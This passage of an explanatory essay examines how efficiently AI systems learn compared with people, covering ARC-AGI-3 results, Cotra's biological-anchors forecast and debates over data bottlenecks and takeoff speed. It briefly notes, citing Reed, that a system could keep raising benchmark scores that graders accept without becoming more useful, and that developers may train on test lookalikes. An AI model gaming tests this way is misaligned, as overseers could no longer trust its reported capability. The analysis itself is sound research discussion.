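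The foundation also excludes results on the public games from its official leaderboard, because a program can score 100% on them by replaying human moves. Researchers still use these games to develop harnesses. *VISTA* (2026), for instance, tests a visual harness on all 25 public games.

ARC Prize now reports scores for both set-ups. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, since it treats them all alike. The adapter seems fairer for comparing a model with a person, who remembers at least some of the reasoning behind earlier moves. According to TNW, many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with the adapter to Sol's 7.8% in the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%.

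### What a near-perfect score leaves open

ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games have a narrow format, fixed goals and rules that always give the same result for the same move. Much of what people learn is messier, and it is often unclear exactly when they have succeeded.

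*Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a 2026 critique of definitions of AGI, raises a related worry about Chollet's approach, which is that a test built around one class of puzzle may measure aptitude for that class instead of general intelligence.

Some of the early gap may also have come from people's visual and spatial knowledge instead of faster learning. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes five text games that imitate the logic of public ARC-AGI-3 games without the grids. People did not have the advantage in number of steps that they had in the original games. This evidence is limited because there were only five games and the text versions could not reproduce the spatial puzzles exactly.

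### Is it really first contact?

A more serious objection is that a model may have had a lot of relevant practice before it sees a new game. Anthropic released Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 was public, so it could have trained the model on similar puzzles. The Decoder raises this possibility but has no evidence that Anthropic trained the model on the actual games.

Results on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzles by Guanghan Ning, fit the suspicion. Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. In one puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move, so it must have guessed them from earlier knowledge rather than learned them from the game. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below Opus 4.8.

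The foundation had seen something similar with its older puzzles, in which a solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the puzzles' numbering for colours in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither the numbering nor the name of the test. *ARC-AGI-3* treats this as strong evidence that the model's training included a lot of ARC data. The foundation made the new private games different from the public ones so that this kind of preparation would help less, but a developer can still generate large numbers of lookalike games.

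People also bring prior knowledge to these tests. The LessWrong post that Byrnes was answering interprets the ARC results as evidence that models need fewer examples of a new pattern when their earlier learning is richer. On this view, prior training explains fast learning without discrediting it. That is reasonable if the training was broad. But if it consisted of thousands of near-copies of the test, the model has shown skill at a familiar type of puzzle, which Chollet set out to exclude.

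### AdA: quick to adapt, slow to train

DeepMind's adaptive agent, AdA, shows how both counts can be accurate for one system. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes how DeepMind trained AdA by reinforcement learning on an enormous variety of generated tasks in a simulated 3D world. DeepMind then gave AdA several attempts at each of a set of tasks it had not seen in training. It improved from one attempt to the next about as quickly as people did.

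AdA's parameters stayed fixed during these tests, so it kept what it learned about a new task only in its memory of recent attempts, much as a language model learns from context. It had learned how to use that memory during its long training run. It would try something, observe the result and act on it in the next attempt. A first-contact count for AdA covers only those few attempts, while a lifetime count also includes the whole training run.

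The two counts are connected by the number of new tasks that the earlier training helps with:

experience per task = earlier training ÷ number of tasks + practice on the new task

Suppose a hypothetical agent has 100 machine years of training, or 876,600 hours, and needs half an hour to learn each new game. If it learns only one game, training and learning take 876,600.5 hours in total. If it learns a million games, each game's share of the training is about 53 minutes, so the total per game is less than an hour and a half. Developers can copy a trained agent and use it on many tasks at once, whereas a person's childhood prepares only that person.

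Someone with a trained system can use the first-contact count to predict how many mistakes the system will make before it becomes competent at a new job, which matters most where mistakes have serious consequences. The lifetime count is better for judging what it would take to build such a system from scratch, or whether its learning algorithm is as efficient as a person's. It also indicates how much preparation a developer might have to repeat for a job that the earlier training doesn't cover.

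ARC-AGI-3 limits how much a model can practice on the new task, but not how much it has read or played beforehand. Byrnes's driving test would limit both, since it allows a simulated childhood and then a learner's few hours in a car.

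## Which measure matters for takeoff

A system that needs thousands of years of experience may still learn in weeks if its developer can supply the experience quickly enough. For a task that runs in a simulator, the time depends on hardware:

learning time = experience needed ÷ (copies × speed)

For a task that nobody can simulate, it depends on how fast the experience happens:

learning time = experience needed ÷ rate at which the world supplies it

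Suppose a skill takes 10,000 years of experience to learn. With 100,000 copies of a simulator running at normal speed, a developer could supply that in 36.5 days. Collecting it by recording 1,000 people doing the job would take 10 years even if they worked without a break, and about 44 years if each worked 2,000 hours a year.

A method that needed only a hundredth of the experience would save about five weeks of simulated training, but almost 10 years of non-stop recording. Sample efficiency therefore affects the pace of takeoff much more where good simulators don't exist.

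Many jobs fall somewhere in between. The amount of experience that has to come from the real world can matter more than the total. For example, if simulators could supply 99% of the 10,000 years, the 1,000 people could supply the remaining 100 years in 36.5 days of non-stop recording.

Both formulas ignore some limits on parallel practice. Training updates happen in sequence, as they did for OpenAI Five, and extra copies can't shorten a single long attempt. If it takes a year to find out whether a business plan worked, a million simultaneous attempts still take a year, unless a computer can simulate the year in less time.

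### How Cotra turned experience into a forecast

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) used experience, measured in subjective time, to estimate how much computation it would take to train transformative AI. She defined this roughly as AI that could make the economy grow ten times as fast. According to the French AI safety centre CeSIA, a subjective second for a language model corresponds to three or four words, about what a person reads in a second. A subjective year is therefore a human-equivalent year of experience.

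Her main formula is:

training computation = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of operations the model performs per subjective second. K × P^α is the number of training samples it needs, which grows with its parameter count, P. K and α are constants estimated partly from existing systems. H is the effective horizon length, which Epoch AI describes as the amount of data needed to tell whether a change to the system has made it better or worse. A model that predicts text gets feedback on every token, so its horizon can be about a second. A model that learns to run a company might need years of experience for each useful sample.

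Cotra's example is a model that can learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. She assumed a horizon of one hour, 3 billion parameters and 10¹¹ operations per subjective second. The formula then gives about 65 billion samples of an hour each, or 7.4 million years of play. She put the cost at $200 million, which she thought made it unsurprising that nobody had built one by 2020. (Her printed calculation has 10¹¹ in place of the parameter count, but her answer matches 3 billion.)

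She considered three ranges of horizon for transformative AI. The figures in the experience column below are her median computation divided by 10¹⁶, her central estimate of F, so they are approximate. The weights are the probabilities she gave each range, as CeSIA reports them.

| Median horizon | Median computation | Implied experience | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 seconds | 10³¹ operations | 32 million years | 15% |
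| 8.8 hours | 3 × 10³⁴ operations | 95 billion years | 30% |
| 1 year | 10³⁸ operations | 320 trillion years | 20% |

Even the figure in the first row is about 700 times OpenAI Five's 45,000 years. The long horizons come from her view that transformative AI would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. Evolution probably selected people for that ability over many generations, so she thought it might take months or years of experience to tell which of two similar models learns better.

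A real job combines skills that give quick feedback with skills that don't, and the average horizon depends heavily on the mix. Suppose 80% of the training samples last a second, 80% of the rest last ten times as long, and so on up to 32 years. The average horizon is then 15 minutes, but if the share at each stage is 20% instead, it is 4.4 years. OpenAI Five is some evidence for short horizons. According to Cotra, it reached strong play with a horizon of only about two minutes, largely because its skill in fast combat made up for mediocre strategy.

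Her report also includes a simpler estimate, the lifetime anchor, which starts from the computation a human brain performs by the age of 32:

10¹⁵ operations a second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ operations

That is only about ten times the computation used to train AlphaStar. Cotra raised it by a factor of about 1,000, partly because existing systems already needed far more experience than a person. She estimated that GPT-3 had read for 100 subjective lifetimes, OpenAI Five had played for 200 and AlphaStar for 10,000. In years, she gave 7,000 for OpenAI Five, about a sixth of OpenAI's total, and 400,000 for AlphaStar, about 30 times the estimate for its whole league. Correcting these figures would probably change little, because she chose the factor of 1,000 "somewhat arbitrarily". She was also sceptical of the anchor, since companies could already have afforded a training run near the low end of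 its range and had not produced transformative AI.

According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, which compares Cotra's forecast with later data, she was close on spending and chip prices but far too low on algorithmic progress. She estimated it at about 30% a year, and the later estimate is about 200%. At that rate, developers each year need only a third as much computation as the year before to get the same result.

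Cotra's method treats extra experience as extra computation, much as the simulator formula does. Her estimates assume developers will have the data and environments they need. Most of the later disagreement over takeoff is about whether they will have them.

### One training run, many workers

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel calls current training extremely inefficient but argues that this need not prevent AI from automating common office work. A person who had to read every public code repository before becoming a competent programmer would not be worth training, because life is too short and the person could then work on only one project at a time. A company can train a model on all that code at once and spread the cost over billions of sessions.

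At that scale, training a model can be worthwhile even if its experience ratio is very large. If a model needs 10,000 years of simulated practice and its copies then do the work of a million people, the practice comes to less than four days for each person's worth of work.

The best argument for judging takeoff by elapsed time is that it measures how long the rest of the world has to react. AlphaGo Zero, AlphaStar and OpenAI's Rerun each reached the top level of play in its game in a run of about two months or less. If future systems learn economically important skills that quickly, the world will have about two months to react, whether the run contains 100 years of experience or 10,000.

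Companies are also paying to extend this approach to more tasks. According to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, AI companies' spending on outside data has risen to billions of dollars a year. By some guesses, they also use about 20% of their computing to generate data, which would add billions more. Tom Davidson, a researcher who expects a fast takeoff, told the publication that "the market economy will find a way."

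But sharing a model among many users only reduces the experience needed per user. If the recordings take 10 years to collect, a billion future sessions won't shorten that time. The argument works best for tasks such as programming, where much of the data already exists and software can check many of the results.

Patel accepts that some jobs, including software engineering, present problems every day that differ from anything in the training data. He would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than it is now.

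### Work that has no simulator

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that automating AI research would not quickly produce a system that is superhuman at everything. In his view, AI systems become good at what they can practise, and for most jobs AI companies have nothing for them to practise on. The internet contains plenty of advice about negotiating or raising money, but few step-by-step records of people doing either. Programming is unusual because the code is both the work and the record of it. Reed compares learning other jobs from text to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games.

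He argues that better sample efficiency wouldn't solve this, because a system that learns a thousand times as much from each example still learns nothing when it has no examples.

Reed also doubts that simulators could fill the gap. Researchers who don't understand a job can't tell whether simulated practice has made a system better at it. Even in programming, he notes, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automated graders accept on SWE-bench, a standard coding test. An isolated system could keep raising its scores on such tests without becoming more useful. His title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it their target.

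Other information doesn't exist until people act. For example, nobody knows for certain which product customers will prefer until someone offers it to them, so even a very intelligent simulator would have to guess. Reed concludes that superhuman skill in most fields will require companies to deploy AI throughout the economy and learn from the results.

In an example Reed gave Transformer, every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wears a camera, describes the work aloud and answers the AI's questions. He thinks developers would need months of this data to begin, the first attempt would fail, and they would then have to learn how to use such data. Delays like these could stretch a takeoff by several years.

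Money doesn't always remove the delay. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds training environments for AI companies. To train models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the material a model reads, his company needs experts in such attacks, and it can hire only a limited number of them. He said recordings of experts at work are probably too unstructured for current methods, though this could change.

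Reed's point about zero examples is less decisive than it sounds. A new employee also starts without experience of that particular job and learns during the first weeks of work. A system that learned as efficiently could do the same, so a lack of data beforehand might delay it only briefly. Reed answers that researchers could not develop such a system in isolation, because they would need a varied set of real problems to compare learning methods.

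Widespread use would also increase the supply of experience. A million copies working without a break would produce 10,000 years of experience in under four days, if customers let the developer use the records. Reed's argument is therefore strongest against a takeoff inside a closed data centre. Once companies use AI widely, the more important limits are access to the records and how long each attempt takes. Safety can also limit how quickly developers try each new version, as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out in a case study of self-driving cars that Transformer cites.

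According to Transformer, the two sides disagree more about when AI will transform the world than about whether it will. One side expects the change to start within months of AI research being automated, while the other expects it to take longer, perhaps five years or even 20 or more. Both accept that some results, such as finding out which medicines slow ageing, will take time however intelligent the system is.

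### What the human brain implies

Byrnes sees the inefficiency of current AI as a sign that people have yet to discover a far better learning algorithm. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he argues that the human brain proves such an algorithm exists. The brain's design has to fit in a fairly small genome, and it enabled people to invent farming, computers and rockets, none of which existed in the environment where it evolved. He attributes this ability mainly to the cortex, the brain's outer layer. He describes the cortex as a more or less uniform learning algorithm with about 100 million repeating units, though nobody yet knows how it works.

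On this view, a large experience ratio today makes a slow takeoff less likely, because it leaves more room for a sudden improvement. Byrnes expects superintelligence to come from a different kind of AI, not from language models. He expects this AI to go from seeming irrelevant to far surpassing people within two years, and possibly within a single training run. He guesses that this would take up to 30 person-years of research, while by his account the rapid takeoff in the widely read scenario *AI 2027* involves millions.

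He also guesses that a system with human ability could learn from scratch on about one gaming GPU, with a thousandth of the computation used to train language models in 2022. Developers would then speed up and parallelise the training until it took a couple of weeks. By the simulator formula, fitting 18 years of experience into two weeks requires copies × speed of about 470. OpenAI Five averaged 250 years a day, which is about 91,000 by the same formula, so the amount of computing would not be the main difficulty.

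The order of learning might matter. What a child learns at ten depends on what it learned at five, so 470 copies that each practise for two weeks don't get the same experience as one person who grows up over 18 years. Running one copy 470 times as fast would avoid this problem, but only if the copy learned in a simulated world good enough to replace a childhood.

Byrnes argues that such a valuable algorithm could still be undiscovered, despite the common objection that somebody would already have found it. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs of this kind are rare, but notes that a million-dollar prize has not produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. Even a simple solution can take a long time to find. Researchers were confused for decades about how to infer causes from data before Judea Pearl and others developed what Byrnes calls a simple and elegant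 framework.

Another objection is that machines could compensate for weak learning with speed and large numbers, and so become economically important long before they matched people in every way. Progress would then look gradual. Byrnes replies that gradual progress requires some obstacle that allows impressive systems but keeps them short of superintelligence despite hundreds of person-years of work, and he can't think of one. He compares the new kind of AI to AlphaZero, where reaching a skilled person's level was hard but going far beyond it took little extra work.

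The brain is a good reason not to treat today's experience ratios as permanent. It is much weaker evidence of how quickly researchers could turn a first promising version into a finished one, and Byrnes presents his estimate of 30 person-years for that work as a guess.

Results on Atari games somewhat support his view, since EfficientZero's large gain in sample efficiency came from only three main changes to an existing method. But the gain was uneven even within that narrow kind of task.

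### Could AI researchers close the gap?

*Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) explains how today's inefficient systems might lead to efficient ones. Forethought, the research organisation that published it and where Davidson works, expects AI companies to automate AI research first. AI researchers would then improve AI software in a feedback loop, producing, among other things, a learning method at least as efficient as a person's. AI would learn most other jobs only after that, so nobody would need to collect millions of examples of each one.

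This answers Reed only if a method developed on digital tasks also works elsewhere. Forethought argues that learning methods transfer much better than trained systems do. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but the method behind AlphaZero works for both. The network design behind language models also works for images, sound and robot control. Researchers could test for transfer by developing a method on some digital tasks, then trying it on very different ones, such as specialised accounting software or an online game, and on a few real-world tasks.

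OpenAI trained its robot hand with the same system as OpenAI Five, which supports part of this. But most of the hand's practice went into making the skill work outside the simulator, so a general method can transfer to a new setting and still need much more experience there.

Forethought also argues that the feedback loop doesn't need a growing supply of data. Better software gets the same ability from less computation and data, and researchers can reuse the same data in many experiments. This argument is less certain than it sounds, because Forethought and Reed both think a large part of past software progress may have come from better data. If so, the 200% a year that Cotra missed may partly reflect the work of people who wrote, selected and checked training examples.

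### The cost of unfamiliar techniques

The strongest data limit that Forethought found on the feedback loop is what it calls a paradigm tax:

1. AI reaches parity with people at AI research when a company could make as much progress with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers. The systems would probably still learn less efficiently than people, and would make up for it with speed, numbers and knowledge.
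2. Much of that knowledge would come from human writing. A model understands current techniques because it has read millions of explanations, discussions and programs that use them.
3. The AI systems then invent new techniques, about which no such writing exists. A few papers by the inventors are not enough for a system that needs many varied examples, so it may fall below human ability at using its own inventions.
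4. Developers can pay the cost by having AI write a large and varied set of examples, or by improving how systems learn. Both take work that would otherwise have gone into further progress.

Data quality could cause another slowdown. Developers can currently improve training data by hiring better experts or copying complex software that people have already built. Once AI surpasses the best people, it has to create better examples than any that exist, for instance by thinking about a problem for much longer than usual and learning from the result. Forethought expects this to be harder but possible, partly because setting a difficult problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it.

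Forethought argues that neither cost would stop progress from accelerating, because each would make every step harder by roughly the same amount. Suppose the first step takes 12 months and each later step takes half as long as the one before. The whole series then takes 24 months. If every step takes 50% longer, the series takes 36 months but still accelerates. In general:

total time = c × T ÷ (1 − k)

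T is the length of the first step without the extra cost, k is the length of each step relative to the one before, and c is the extra cost, here 1.5.

The conclusion depends on c staying about the same. If c grows by a factor of g at each step, each step takes k × g times as long as the one before, and progress stops accelerating once k × g reaches 1. When k is 0.5, c would have to double at each step to stop the acceleration, but when k is 0.9 and acceleration is already weak, growth of about 11% would be enough. Forethought has a plausible reason to expect c to stay constant, since every new technique arrives without a body of human writing, but it has no measurement of how c would change.

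Forethought would be surprised if data limits made a software explosion take more than twice as long. It is more concerned about limited computing power. Some software improvements work better in larger training runs, but hardware would grow slowly during a rapid software explosion. If progress were half as fast without larger runs, the slowdown could plausibly prevent an explosion.

### Three hundred years of experience in four months

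Even with an efficient learning method, AI would need some experience of each job. Forethought estimates that if 1,000 people in a job recorded their screens and wore cameras, AI would have 300 years of experience within four months. That is right if it means years of employment, since 1,000 people working for a third of a year adds up to about 333 years. At 2,000 working hours a year, the recordings would contain about 667,000 hours, or 76 machine years.

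Whether that is enough depends on the experience ratio. If a person needs 10,000 hours to master the job, 667,000 hours would be enough for a system with a ratio of up to about 67. Rerun's ratio for Dota was at least 3,300, and a system that inefficient would need the same 1,000 people to record their work for more than 16 years. The four-month estimate therefore assumes that the AI researchers have already made learning much more efficient.

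Watching also differs from practising because a recording shows what an expert did, but not what would have happened if a beginner had made a mistake. AlphaStar became a good player by imitating people, but needed league play to become an outstanding one. A system might be able to learn from its mistakes on the job, but those mistakes would be expensive for some employers.

Some skills are known to only one employee, so AI would have to learn them by following that person, as an apprentice does. Companies may also refuse to share their records, because the knowledge in them often gives a business its advantage. Forethought expects many companies to accept deals in which the AI trained on their data works only for them, though AI would then learn more slowly than if companies pooled their records. Once one company in an industry had such a system, competitors would find it hard not to adopt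 one too. Forethought guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the software explosion.

### Can inefficient learners do the research?

Patel asks whether AI systems that learn less efficiently than people can solve the research problems that would make them efficient, and much of this depends on the answer. If they can, experience ratios could fall sharply during a takeoff, and today's figures would be a poor guide to how long later skills take to learn. If they can't, AI may have to wait for large amounts of new data in each field that lacks a simulator. Byrnes's scenario depends less on the answer, because he thinks human researchers experimenting with small models could find the better algorithm themselves.

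AI research combines fast and slow feedback. An AI company can try a new training method on a small model in hours, and it can run many such trials at once. But a method that helps a small model may not help a large one, and large training runs can take months. If each full-scale test takes two months, the company can run only six in sequence each year, however many AI researchers it has.

Data-efficient training for small models is therefore a good place for AI to start. The AI-run research behind Yang and colleagues' BabyLM model is direct evidence that AI can contribute to sample-efficiency research, though the model's lead was small and the tests gave quick scores.

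AI agents did less well on a test with more open-ended questions. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to work on the central research questions of two high-quality papers that had not yet been published. The agents completed all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either question. The researchers who wrote the two papers graded the work and rejected both results.

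Unlike narrower tests, this design isn't limited to tasks whose answers a program can check. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents are also unlikely to have seen the answers in training. But two papers are a very small sample, and the main agent, Claude Opus 4.8, is no longer among the leading models. Kirgis and colleagues found similar results when they ran GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers. The evidence suggests that mid-2026 agents were much better at carrying out research than at deciding what to try, which is a serious weakness if they are to discover a new way to learn.

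Anthropic's internal figures suggest faster change. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led it, so the figure is much weaker evidence than an independent measurement. Anthropic also reported finding no sustained doubling of progress.

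Those findings are compatible. If the 26% of the work had taken 26% of everyone's time and now took none, the company could move its staff to the other 74% and work at most 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). To double the pace this way, AI would have to do half of the work, and to increase it tenfold, 90%. AIs doing research could exceed these limits by finding better ideas than people would have had, but the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' test lacked that ability. AI's share of the work rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, so it could pass half fairly soon, unless the remaining work is mostly the kind those agents couldn't do.
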